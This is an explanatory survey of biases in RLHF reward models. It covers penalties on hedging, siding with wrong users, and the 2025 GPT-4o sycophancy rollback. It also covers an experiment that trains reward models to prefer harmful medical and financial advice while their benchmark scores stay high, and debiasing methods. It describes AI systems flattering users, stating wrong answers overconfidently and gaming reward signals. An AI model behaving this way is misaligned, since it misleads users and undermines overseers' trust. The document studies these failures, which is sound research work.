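In the Everest example, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 70 °C" should score lower than a plain "70 °C" but higher than a plain "100 °C". A hedged "100 °C" should also score higher than a plain one.

The reward models often did not follow this order. The first two columns of numbers below are averages over the four datasets, and guessing would give 50% in both. The last column shows how much accuracy fell when the right answer was hedged.

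| Reward model | Hedged right answer beats plain wrong one | Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong one | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 40% | 34% | 9.4 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | 28% | 5% | 30.6 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | 53% | 13% | 23.1 |
| Ai2, Llama 8B | 52% | 26% | 22.6 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 46% | 5% | 27.1 |

The reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points when the right answer was hedged. None then did much better than guessing, and three did worse. When both answers were wrong, the models usually scored the unhedged one higher, so a policy would earn more reward by stating its wrong answers confidently.

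A reward model that can't tell which of two answers is right could still do well by penalizing hedges, as long as the policy's hedges reflect real uncertainty. In *Wrong with Confidence*, a language model's hedged answers were wrong more often than its unhedged ones. Those error rates imply that when exactly one of a hedged and an unhedged answer is right, it is the unhedged one about 73% of the time, assuming the two answers are otherwise independent.

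But a reward model that makes its own estimate of whether an answer is correct should rely less on the hedge. To check this, Fein and colleagues split the questions by whether a reward model ranked the plain answers correctly. They then compared the plain right answer with the hedged one. A reward model that scored the right answer below a wrong one had in effect rated it as doubtful, so it should have scored the hedged version higher.

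The models mostly preferred the plain version to the one expressing doubt, even when they had ranked the answers wrongly. The Skywork Llama model preferred the plain version 93% to 100% of the time on questions it had ranked correctly and 87% to 100% of the time on those it had ranked wrongly. One exception was the Ai2 model, which did better on a dataset of trivia questions with plausible wrong answers. It preferred the plain version 84.6% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly, but only 23.5% of the time when it had ranked them wrongly.

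In a related test, the researchers added "confidence: low", "confidence: medium" or "confidence: high" to the right answer and recorded which version each reward model scored highest. They calculated the correlation between that confidence level and whether the model had picked the right answer unaided. The correlation would be high if a model favored high confidence only on questions it could answer, and zero if it always favored high confidence.

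The correlations were 0.35 for the Skywork Llama model, 0.27 for the Ai2 model, 0.18 and 0.07 for the two Skywork Qwen models, and 0.00 for DeBERTa. The better models weakly connect stated confidence with correctness. The test depends on bare labels that chatbots seldom use, so it may underestimate how well the models handle doubt expressed in ordinary sentences.

The same caution applies to the hedging test. Fein and colleagues' results show that reward models give lower scores to answers with a fixed phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure", which gives the reader no reason for the doubt. The results don't show how the models score a hedge that adds information, such as the note in answer A that the boiling point varies a little with the weather. Reward models might penalize that kind of hedge less heavily.

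### Siding with the user

A chatbot can match a user's tone or opinions, or it can agree with a factual mistake. Reward models seem to handle these differently. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested the first kind of agreement, using answers that validated the user's opinion and echoed their language. People chose these answers about half the time, and the reward models chose them slightly less often. Three general-purpose language models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose them 75% to 85% of the time. Replacing the reward model with any of these judges would have made the problem worse.

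Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models favor agreeing with a user about facts. They selected questions on which a reward model scored the right answer highest, then added a sentence in which the user suggests an answer, such as "I think the answer is 100 °C." The table shows how often the reward model then favored the user's answer.

| Reward model | User is wrong | User is right | Difference (points) |
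|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 63% | 60% | −3 |
| Ai2, Llama 8B | 58% | 100% | 41 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% | 41 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 31% | 89% | 59 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% | 72 |

An ideal reward model would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. Every model sided with a wrong user on at least 24% of questions, although it had picked the right answer before the user spoke. The rates were generally highest in maths, at 76% for the Ai2 model and 51% for the Skywork Llama model.

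The first column alone is misleading about the DeBERTa model, which sided with the user about equally often whether the user was right or wrong, even though it had answered all of these questions correctly unaided. If it simply preferred agreement, its accuracy would have stayed high when the user was right. The model seems to have been guessing on many of these questions, so almost any change to the prompt might have changed its choice. The Ai2 model's figures look much more like a preference for agreement, because it sided with the user nearly every time the user was right and more than half the time when the user was wrong.

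Deferring to a user can also help. On questions that the reward models had gotten wrong unaided, the Ai2 model switched to the right answer 70% to 96% of the time when the user suggested it, depending on the dataset. The other models did so 19% to 69% of the time. Whether this makes up for the harm depends on how often users are right.

Suppose a reward model with the Skywork Qwen 8B model's rates can answer 80 of 100 questions correctly without suggestions from users. It would make about 5 more correct choices if users always suggested the right answer, and about 19 fewer if they always suggested a wrong one. Users would have to be right nearly four times in five before their suggestions improved its choices overall, and people who know the answer that reliably probably don't ask a chatbot very often.

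Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, define the problem more formally. For a prompt in which the user states or implies something false, they divide the starting model's possible answers into those that endorse the claim and those that correct it. The reward favors sycophancy on that prompt if

average score of endorsing answers > average score of correcting answers

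They report that this happens on a nontrivial share of prompts in benchmark datasets. The definition excludes errors that the policy would have made without a hint from the user, so it separates sycophancy from ignorance.

Shapira and colleagues trace the gap to the labels. They argue that a reward model learns its raters' preferences, so any systematic tilt towards agreement is a "statistical footprint" of the feedback. This would follow if the model reproduced those preferences perfectly, but it could also develop a tilt of its own by extending a pattern beyond the cases raters saw. For example, most statements users make are true, so answers that agree with them usually deserve a high rating. A reward model could learn from honest ratings that agreement is good, and then reward it even when the user is wrong.

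Preference labels can be biased even when the rater is a language model. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the language model Gemma produced the labels under the guidance of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. Researchers then used these labels to fit a reward model that gives each behavior in a list its own weight. The weight for sycophancy was positive, so the written rule had not kept sycophancy out of the labels.

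### Answer order and familiar styles

Length, hedging and agreement are at least somewhat related to quality. Fein and colleagues also tested features that should have no effect on the reward. In one test, the question listed four options in a sentence ("The answer is either…"), and they moved the correct option from first to last. The answer that the reward model scored stayed exactly the same.

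The DeBERTa model did better when the correct option came last, by 13 to 37 points depending on the dataset, while the newer models generally did better when it came first. The Skywork Llama model had a gap of 24 points in maths but no more than about 3 points on the other three datasets. The Ai2 model's largest gap was also in maths, at 18 points.

When the researchers used options lettered A to D, accuracy also varied with the position of the correct answer. For the newer models, the standard deviation across the four positions ranged from less than 1 point to 17 points. Few people ask a chatbot multiple-choice questions, so the direct harm is probably limited. But the correct answer appeared in every position equally often, so its position gave no information about which answer was correct.

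Another test examined whether reward models favor the writing style of particular language models. The researchers took 4,800 answers from 24 language models and measured how probable each answer was under ten models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They then compared each model's probability for an answer with the median of the other nine. An answer with a high relative probability under Qwen2.5-7B, for example, reads more like that model's writing than the others'.

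These figures correlated only weakly with the reward models' scores, with correlations averaging 0.08 to 0.12 in absolute size. Squaring a correlation roughly estimates the share of the variation in scores it accounts for, which is about 1% here. Some correlations were larger. All five reward models gave higher scores to answers typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37, the largest of which would account for about 14% of the variation.

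Fein and colleagues interpret this as sensitivity to style, but it could partly be a response to quality. The Skywork Llama model's scores correlated most positively with the styles of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1, and most negatively with those of the two Llama 2 models, which are older and weaker. Answers that resemble a better model's writing may simply be better answers. Separating the two would require a test that puts the same content into different models' styles.

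Reward models also show little sign of favoring the language model they started from. The two Skywork models built on Qwen3 correlated at only 0.06 and −0.05 with the styles of their own starting models, although the Skywork Llama model correlated at 0.19 with the style of Llama 3.1.

### Do reward models go further than their raters?

Fein and colleagues' tests show that hedging, agreement and padding can outweigh correctness in reward models' scores. Because the tests included no human raters, they can't show whether reward models exaggerate their raters' preferences. Raters trust an assertive tone too, and some might have chosen a plainly stated wrong answer over a hedged right one.

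Stiennon and colleagues had people and reward models compare the same summaries with improved versions of them. Overall, the larger of two reward models preferred the improved version 82.8% of the time, almost as often as people did (84.1%). The gap was large only for summaries that had become shorter, where the model preferred the improved version about 14 points less often than people did. The model had learned most of what people valued in a summary but gave length more weight than they did.

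The evidence from Singhal and colleagues is less direct. In one of their datasets, raters had chosen the longer answer 55.7% of the time, and the correlation between the reward model's scores and length among answers to the same question was 0.72. This high correlation does not necessarily mean that the model exaggerated the raters' preference. A model that had learned exactly the 55.7% preference and nothing else would also score the longer answer higher almost every time, though by only about 0.23 in a typical pair.

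Singhal and colleagues also found better evidence of exaggeration. In the overwhelming majority of comparisons that the reward model got badly wrong, scoring the rejected answer far above the preferred one, it had followed length. A 55.7% preference, learned accurately, would not justify such large score gaps. They suggest that a small number of easy training examples, in which the longer answer was clearly better, had an outsized influence.

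Bharadwaj and colleagues' study is still the best comparison of more recent reward models with people. It suggests that the models are much more tolerant than people of jargon and vagueness, and probably of length. They don't seem to favor structure or sycophancy more than people do. Some of the excess may be due to other features that often occur alongside these. Lamparth and colleagues found a link between length and sycophancy in the answers of eight language models, so a reward model that seems to favor one may be responding partly to the other.

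Testing reward models on unedited answers can avoid the problems of rewriting. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes a test set drawn from a public collection of 140,000 human votes on chatbot answers. It includes only pairs where people chose the shorter answer over one that was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. People voted on the original answers, so their preference for the shorter one is real.

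A low score on such a test wouldn't prove that a reward model exaggerates raters' preference for longer answers. If 60% of raters would choose the longer answer for each pair, a reward model that had learned this exactly would score 0%, because the test keeps only the votes for the shorter answer. To measure exaggeration, researchers would also need the pairs in which the longer answer won, and several votes on each pair.

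## What shows that reward models respond to content?

A reward model's scores may depend heavily on an answer's content, even though hedges, padding and paraphrases can change which answer it scores higher. The best evidence that content matters comes from tests where style favors the wrong answer, such as the hard comparisons in RM-Bench.

Suppose a reward model scored answers by style alone and preferred formatted answers to plain ones. It would choose the formatted answer whether that answer was right or wrong. Each easy comparison in RM-Bench has a matching hard comparison with the styles swapped, so this model's accuracy on the two sets would add up to 100%. The total would be the same for any other fixed preference among the styles, including a dislike of long answers. A total above 100% must come from some other difference between right and wrong answers.

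The scores below come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduced the Skywork V2 series. The last column adds the easy and hard scores.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy + hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style alone (hypothetical) | any | about 50% | any | 100 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B (2024) | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% | 131 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 145 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 162 |
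| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 184 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B, experimental version | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 191 |

Even the 2024 model, which did worse than chance on hard comparisons, was responding to more than style. The experimental model is much stronger evidence that reward models respond to content. It got 93.5% of the hard comparisons right, which a model that used style alone could do only by getting 93.5% of the easy ones wrong.

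The sum of a reward model's accuracies on hard and easy comparisons helps to distinguish a more accurate model from one that only prefers a different style. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, reweighted the training data of a 9-billion-parameter reward model to reduce its style bias. Accuracy on hard comparisons rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, but accuracy on easy ones fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, so the sum stayed at about 130.

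On RewardBench 2, a reward model has to pick the one right answer out of four, so random guessing would score 25%. The Skywork V2 Llama model scores 84.1%, and its experimental version scores 86.5%. *Skill-RM* (2026), which uses the language model Qwen3.5-27B as a judge, reports 85.0% on RewardBench 2 and 91.5% on RM-Bench.

In tests by Fein and colleagues, this same Skywork V2 Llama model often scored an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged right one. This is compatible with the RM-Bench result, because RM-Bench varies length and formatting but not hedging, and a reward model can learn to ignore one kind of style while another still distorts its scores.

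### Telltale cues in the benchmarks

A high score is weaker evidence if right and wrong answers differ in ways unrelated to correctness. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) searched RewardBench 2 for such differences. They had a language model propose simple patterns, such as "contains an apology", and kept those that predicted the right answer in two separate parts of the data. The table compares their findings with the Skywork V2 Llama model's scores.

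| Part of RewardBench 2 | What the wrong answers do | Cue | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Go along with a request they should decline | Right answers apologize or refuse | 96.7% |
| Focus | Stray from the question | Wrong answers differ in length and formatting | 98.4% |
| Factuality | Contain false statements | Right answers more often have section headings | 84.6% |
| Maths | Reach the wrong result | Right answers more often say "let me help you solve this step by step" | 77.6% |
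| Precise instructions | Break a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | None found | 66.3% |

Some of these cues are part of the content. A refusal is the right answer to every question in the safety part, so a reward model should score it highly. But a model that favored refusals everywhere would also do well there, even if it couldn't recognize a harmful request.

The maths cue is harder to defend. Of the answers containing the phrase, 86% were right, compared with 25% of all answers. Twenty language models wrote answers for the benchmark, and one of the better ones probably uses the phrase often. A reward model could gain a few points by recognizing that model's style. Ravuru and Srivastava looked only for cues in the answers, so their study doesn't show whether any reward model uses them.

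Wrong answers that a language model was told to write may be recognizable from surface features such as length. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) tried to separate true from false answers in 14 benchmarks without using the questions, from six features covering negation, hedging, length and vocabulary. Their classifier was almost perfect on HaluEval QA, where false answers averaged 11.2 words and true ones 2.3. The 14 included none of the reward-model benchmarks discussed here, but the factuality part of RewardBench 2 also contains answers from models told to make subtle errors. Two language models judged which answers in that part were accurate, so a reward model could score well partly by making the same mistakes as those judges.

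Careful benchmark construction reduces how well style alone predicts the better answer, but doesn't eliminate the problem. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that classifiers using only style identified its better answers at most 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

The precise-instructions section is therefore the most convincing part of RewardBench 2, even though reward models score lowest on it. Malik and colleagues collected answers that language models had written without being told to fail, and used a program to check whether each one obeyed the rule. Ravuru and Srivastava tested 95 possible cues and found none that worked, although they caution that their method could have missed a more complicated one. With 160 questions, a score of 66.3% is far above the 25% expected from guessing. A reward model that ignored the request would have no information about whether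 the letter "u" mattered. This is evidence that the reward depends on whether the answer does what the user asked, which is part of its substance, but not that it depends on whether the answer is true.

### From one language to another

A reward model that had only learned to reward certain English phrases would be of little use in Turkish. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) tested whether older reward models work across languages. They trained reward models on ratings of summaries in six languages and of chatbot answers in three, then used each reward model to improve a language model that wrote in a different language.

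In the best case, people preferred the improved model's output to the original's more than 70% of the time. For summaries, a language-model judge rated the one selected using the foreign reward model as better 58.8% of the time on average across all 30 language combinations, where 50% would mean no improvement.

Reward models trained in a different language from the policy's sometimes even worked better than those trained in the same language. Wu and colleagues suggest that a same-language reward model learns to favor particular words, which the policy can exploit. They found only weak support for this. A formula based on word counts alone explained 65% of the variation in scores when a reward model judged the language it was trained on and 63% when it judged another.

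Translation, however, preserves length, lists, numbers and many names. The reward models for chatbot answers were sometimes less accurate than a rule based only on length. They agreed with that rule 72.6% of the time, compared with the 56.6% expected from their accuracy alone. The transfer therefore rules out a reward model that depends on particular phrases, but not one that depends heavily on length.

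Later studies provide a better argument against length as the explanation for reward models' scores. *Relic* (2025) found that reward models trained on widely used languages are often unreliable in Indian languages with little training text. A preference for length should transfer to these languages, because a long answer is just as easy to recognize in them. Reward models that depend on understanding the text should do worse, as *Relic* found.

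Transfer also works between languages with little in common. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) trained judges on English, Spanish or Basque, which is unrelated to the other two. Training in one language improved judgments in the others, though training in the language being judged worked best. *CroCo* (2026) reports that the Skywork V2 Qwen 8B model can pick the better answer in 23 languages other than English. But the benchmark consists of translated pairs, and the longer answer in English will usually be longer in translation. Translating the hard comparisons from RM-Bench would be a more demanding test.

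### Teaching a reward model to prefer harmful advice

*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) is the most direct attempt to separate content from style. It examines whether reward models show emergent misalignment, the tendency of a language model trained on one narrow kind of harmful behavior to become harmful in unrelated situations.

A language model wrote 1,000 medical questions and 1,000 personal finance questions, each with a harmful answer and a sound one. In one example, a two-year-old has had a first seizure during a fever. Both answers correctly give a febrile seizure as the likely diagnosis. The sound one says that a doctor should see the child that day, while the harmful one says there is usually no need to rush to the emergency department.

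Puri and Prakash matched the answers for length and hedging. In the medical set, harmful answers averaged 221 tokens and 5.8 hedging words, and sound ones averaged 235 tokens and 5.9 hedging words. They generated the sound answers in a separate request so that the writing model wouldn't contrast the two in style. They then labeled the harmful answers as the preferred ones and trained two Skywork V2 reward models on either the medical or the financial pairs. For comparison, they trained versions on medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the label favored the politer one.

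A different language model wrote the test, which had 799 pairs covering eight subjects, including law, sports and computer security. Before the extra training, both reward models scored the sound answer higher in all 799 pairs. The two kinds of answer were about the same length (174 and 179 tokens), so no rule based on length could have come close to that result. Harmful answers contained slightly more hedges, but the Llama model's score gaps had almost no correlation with the difference in hedging (0.07).

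The table shows what happened to the Llama model. The average scores are calculated from measurements in the paper.

| Extra training | Average score, sound | Average score, harmful | Harmful answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1 | −7.0 | 0% |
| Politer medical answers | 0.1 | −2.9 | 9.5% |
| Harmful medical answers | 0.0 | 2.6 | 87.6% |
| Harmful financial answers | −0.8 | 2.8 | 97.6% |

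The new preference extended to subjects outside the training data. The version trained on medical pairs preferred the harmful answer in 86.0% of pairs on the other seven subjects, and the version trained on finance did so in 97.3%. Advice about seizures shares little vocabulary with advice about passwords or retirement accounts. The reward model must already have represented something common to bad advice on all these subjects, because otherwise 1,000 pairs on one subject could hardly have reversed its preferences on the rest.

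Puri and Prakash also examined how the models represent answers internally. A reward model of this type converts an answer into a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow, and the score depends on how far the arrow points in one fixed direction. Before the extra training, the arrows for sound and harmful answers were 27.6° apart. Every kind of extra training, including on politeness, reduced this to about 4° and shrank the gap between the scores. Only training on the harmful pairs reversed which answer scored higher. After 10 of 63 training steps on the medical pairs, most of the gap had disappeared, but the model preferred the harmful answer in only 8.1% of cases. Puri and Prakash therefore conclude that the gap shrinks first and that the content of the training pairs determines which answer ends up scoring higher.

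The comparison with politeness is confounded by length and style. The politer answers were 29% longer, contained 37% more hedges, and had an exclamation mark in 41% of pairs, while the other answers never had one. After training on these pairs, the model's score gaps correlated more strongly with hedging (0.26), so it had learned a surface feature of the pairs. A fairer control would reward a harmless difference in content between answers of the same length and style.

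Puri and Prakash acknowledge that the harmful answers also tended to be more reassuring. A reward model that had learned to favor reassurance could do so on any subject. To limit this problem, they asked for half the harmful answers to recommend a dangerous action and half to discourage a necessary one. Still, reassurance is partly a matter of tone, so the study can't completely separate it from bad advice.

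The models learned something narrower than a general preference for harm. On the safety part of RewardBench 2, the two harmful versions of the Llama model lost 6.6 and 11.0 points but still picked the right answer most of the time. On open-ended questions, such as what the user should do when bored, they preferred the harmful answer in 17% and 37% of pairs.

### Truth, plausibility and outcomes

A reward model can respond to an answer's content without tracking whether it is true. For example, it could give a low score to the invented "autumn hormone" because the claim fits badly with the other text about leaves in its underlying language model's training data. For most facts, judging plausibility gives the same result as judging truth, but the results differ when a false belief is common, such as the idea that water always boils at 100 °C.

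A reward model could beat chance on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, without responding to content. The six surface features that Namjoo and colleagues used could identify its true answers 68.9% of the time, mainly because true answers to such questions often contain "no" or "not". They have released a smaller version with 476 pairs in which these features hardly help, so high accuracy on it would be better evidence that a reward model tracks truth than high accuracy on the full benchmark.

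Internal consistency is another possible substitute. Xu and colleagues' experiments with missing and mismatched questions suggested that reward models for maths score a solution on whether it fits together. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) adds that two Skywork V2 models favor coherent, plausible reasoning even when the writer reached the answer only because of a hint, not through that reasoning. This shouldn't count as an error about truth, since the answers were correct and the reward models had only the text as input.

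The source of the labels matters too. The Skywork V2 models learned from 26 million pairs, and language models did much of the labeling, guided by examples that people had checked. For the experimental version, the developers added pairs they had discarded, with the labels reversed, and its scores rose on all seven benchmarks, so many of the original labels on those pairs were probably wrong. The high scores show that a reward model can learn to recognize correct answers from carefully selected labels, but they don't show that it would learn this from ordinary ratings.

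Picking the correct answer also doesn't guarantee a good outcome for the reader. In Planorama, reward models were little better than chance at finding the more helpful plan. *UXBench Pro* (2026) similarly criticizes existing benchmarks for mainly measuring correctness rather than how different users experience an answer.

A benchmark can fail to detect that a reward model has started to prefer harmful answers. After training on harmful financial advice, the Skywork V2 Llama model preferred the harmful answer in nearly every test pair but still scored 79.0% on RewardBench 2. That was slightly higher than the 77.9% scored by the unmodified Qwen 8B model, which never preferred the harmful answer.

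## What happens when a bias is removed or the score is optimised?

Most of the tests so far used fixed sets of answers. A policy in training writes new answers and shifts towards whichever ones score highest, so a reward model's preference that hardly matters on a benchmark can become a regular feature of the policy's answers. Developers can try to remove the preference from the reward model, but this may also change the policy in unintended ways.

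### How a small preference grows

Suppose 55% of raters choose the longer of two equally good answers, and the starting model writes long answers half the time. A reward model that learns the raters' preference exactly will score the longer answer 0.2 higher, because σ(0.2) ≈ 0.55. The formula for the ideal trained policy then gives the effect of training, which is to multiply the odds of a long answer by e^(0.2/β), where β is again the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

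| Penalty strength β | Odds of a long answer | Share of long answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 55 to 1 | 98% |
| 0.02 | about 22,000 to 1 | over 99.9% |

When the penalty weight β is 1, the policy writes long answers as often as raters choose them. It writes long answers almost every time if the penalty is weak, even though the raters were nearly evenly split.

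Optimization also strengthens the preference for correct answers. If being right adds 1.1 points and being long adds 0.2, a short right answer scores 0.9 higher than a long wrong one, and a weaker penalty makes the policy more reliably right. The small length bias determines which answer scores higher when the scores would otherwise be close. If an error is so subtle that being right adds only 0.1, the long wrong answer beats the short right one by 0.1, and with β at 0.05 the policy will write it about seven times as often.

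Real training usually stops well short of this ideal. When Lamparth and colleagues trained a small policy for 600 steps with β at 0.02, its average answer grew only from 192 to 204 tokens. They used a newer reward model with little length bias and capped answers at 256 tokens, so there was little room for growth.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing it three days later because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

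In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an extra reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made the problem worse because it can favor agreeable answers.

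This could happen without any single signal being badly wrong. Suppose the main reward takes 0.3 points off a flattering answer, while the user ratings add 0.5. With the ratings at half weight, the total is −0.05 and training slightly discourages flattery. At full weight, the total is +0.2 and training encourages it.

The model did well on OpenAI's automatic tests before its release, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the model anyway. The company diagnosed the cause afterwards without a controlled experiment, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the thumbs-up data.

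### Changing the training pairs

One group of remedies gives the reward model examples in which the surface feature no longer predicts the winner.

The simplest fix is to train the reward model to ignore differences in wording. Wu and colleagues, who built reWordBench, added a penalty for giving an answer and its paraphrase different scores. The reward model still had to predict preferences, so it couldn't avoid the penalty by scoring everything the same. On RewardBench's harder chat questions, the penalty roughly halved the accuracy lost after rewording. It also helped with kinds of edits that were not in the training data. When the researchers used the new reward model to improve a language model's answers, those answers won up to 59% of comparisons with answers improved using an ordinary reward model.

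Bharadwaj and colleagues instead targeted particular features, such as jargon and vagueness, by creating extra training pairs in which a version with too much of a feature loses to one with less. Their reward model's disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often the model and people chose the version with more of the feature fell further, from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The reward model therefore improved more at matching how often people chose these features overall than at predicting which answer they would prefer in a particular pair.

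A third approach, used by Liu, Xiong and colleagues in *RRM* (2025), pairs each prompt with answers written for different prompts and labels those answers as losers. A long, well-formatted answer that won on its own question now also loses on another, so length and formatting stop predicting the result. This raised a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. Srivastava and colleagues, who combined unrelated questions with deliberately improved and worsened answers, report gains of up to 5.4% on the same benchmark.

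Lamparth and colleagues point out that the guarantee behind *RRM* depends on an assumed causal diagram and on the rule that an answer written for a different question always loses. The rule is reasonable, but it mainly trains the reward model to check relevance. In the Everest example, the long answer that gives 100 °C is relevant, so these extra pairs would do little to show why it should lose.

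### Separating features inside the reward model

Other methods leave the pairs unchanged and try to separate the unwanted feature from the rest of the reward model's representation. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trains two scores from the same internal representation. The first is trained to capture as much of the effect of length as possible, and the second to be unrelated to length. Developers then discard the first and train the policy on the second.

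Removing a bias can also remove useful information. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (2025), Bu, Huo and colleagues found that a two-part design for reducing length bias weakened the link between score and length but also lowered overall accuracy. On prompts where people favored the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled. Balancing the lengths of winners and losers in the training data had the same drawbacks.

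Fein and colleagues edit a reward model that someone has already trained. To find the direction that corresponds to hedging, the researchers average the model's internal numbers for an answer, h, over hedged answers, subtract the average over plain versions of the same answers, and scale the result to length 1. They call this direction p and remove it from every new answer before the model calculates the score:

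h′ = h − (p·h)p

As a simplified example, suppose an answer is represented by two numbers, (3, 4), and the hedging direction is (1, 0). Removing that direction leaves (0, 4), so the score can no longer depend on the 3.

For length, the edit narrowed the gap between normal and padded solutions without lowering accuracy on the normal ones. For hedging, the models had mostly scored plain answers higher regardless of whether they had ranked the question correctly. After the edit, every model scored the plain version higher on questions it had ranked correctly and the hedged version higher on those it had ranked wrongly. The models apparently already contained some information about their own reliability, but a general bias against hedging had hidden it.

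The method did not work well for sycophancy or for the writing styles of particular language models. Fein and colleagues suggest that these features are too entangled with quality and with each other for a single direction to capture them. This makes sense for sycophancy, since agreeing with a user is correct whenever the user is right.

### Reweighting the preference data

Wang and colleagues keep the existing preference pairs but change how much each one counts. They start from a trained reward model and sample several hundred slightly different versions of it that still fit the training data. For each of 74,508 pairs, they check whether the versions that fit this pair better also do better or worse on RM-Bench's easy, normal and hard comparisons. This gives the pair's *susceptibility*, an estimate of how performance on each set would change if the pair counted for more:

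susceptibility = −Cov(error on the benchmark set, error on the pair − average training error)

If versions of the reward model that fit a pair well also make fewer errors on hard comparisons, the covariance is positive and the susceptibility is negative, so giving the pair more weight should reduce those errors. The researchers then choose a target, here more error on easy comparisons and less on normal and hard ones, and calculate the smallest change in the pairs' weights that should achieve it. About 5% of the weights come out negative, and for those pairs the researchers swap the winner and the loser. They then retrain the reward model from scratch.

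Because the weights partly follow length, they also tried a much simpler version that used only the difference in word count between the two answers. The table shows accuracy in single training runs.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy + hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 130 | 74.0% |
| Full method | 74.0% | 68.7% | 54.3% | 128 | 72.5% |
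| Length only | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 118 | 64.6% |

The length-only version did best on the hard comparisons but worse than chance on the easy ones, so its preference had switched from elaborate answers to plain ones. Its lower total suggests it also became less sensitive to correctness. The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers tuned the full method but not the length-only one, and a gentler length-only version might have done better.

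The full method's total hardly changed, but the results varied widely by subject. Averaged over five runs, the total for chat questions improved from 120 to 131, while the total for questions that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, fell from 171 to 141. Comparisons for these harmless questions pair a full answer, which is the right response, with a refusal, and accuracy on the easy version dropped from 96.3% to 52.2%.

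Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a short refusal had lost to an answer at least twice as long. The method had given these pairs little weight, or even reversed them, because they seemed to teach a preference for length. But the pairs also taught the reward model not to refuse harmless requests. Resetting their weights to 1 brought accuracy back to 83.0% and preserved the improvement on the hard comparisons. A target with separate goals for each subject avoided nearly all of the drop but reduced accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 4.3 points.

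Reusing the weights for smaller and larger models of the same family also raised accuracy on hard comparisons, by 16.0 and 13.6 points. For a Llama model, the gain was only 2.8 points. Reuse matters because calculating the weights took about 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. RM-Bench was both the target and the main test, so the gains may be smaller on other benchmarks. Nobody trained a policy on the corrected reward model.

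### A length penalty that made a policy less accurate

Lamparth and colleagues did train policies, and found that removing one bias can strengthen another. They call this *reward bias substitution*.

The researchers started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chatbot, and used the Skywork V2 Llama model as the reward model. The chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt, and training made those with above-average scores more likely. The researchers subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens in the answer, and ran each version four times.

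| | Starting model | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Right answers dropped when a user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

On the trivia questions, the policy had to give an answer and the probability that it was right. With the larger penalty, answers became shorter, as intended, and multiple-choice accuracy held steady. But the policy got many more trivia questions wrong, while its stated confidence rose slightly. Its confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, the right answer had the higher stated confidence 65% of the time, down from 72% without the penalty. Training without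 the penalty left confidence and accuracy almost unchanged, so the penalty must have caused the shift.

The proposed explanation is that hedges add length and lower the score from this reward model, so cutting them is an easy way to shorten an answer and raise its score. This fits Fein and colleagues' earlier tests of the same reward model, but Lamparth and colleagues did not check it directly. They also did not measure whether the penalized policies refused more questions.

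The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, and 15 of those came from the fall in accuracy rather than the rise in confidence. The penalty may therefore have mainly damaged the policy's ability to answer open questions, with the extra confidence as a minor side effect. The size of the damage is uncertain, since the 95% interval for accuracy under the larger penalty runs from 29% to 52%. With the smaller penalty, the changes could be due to chance.

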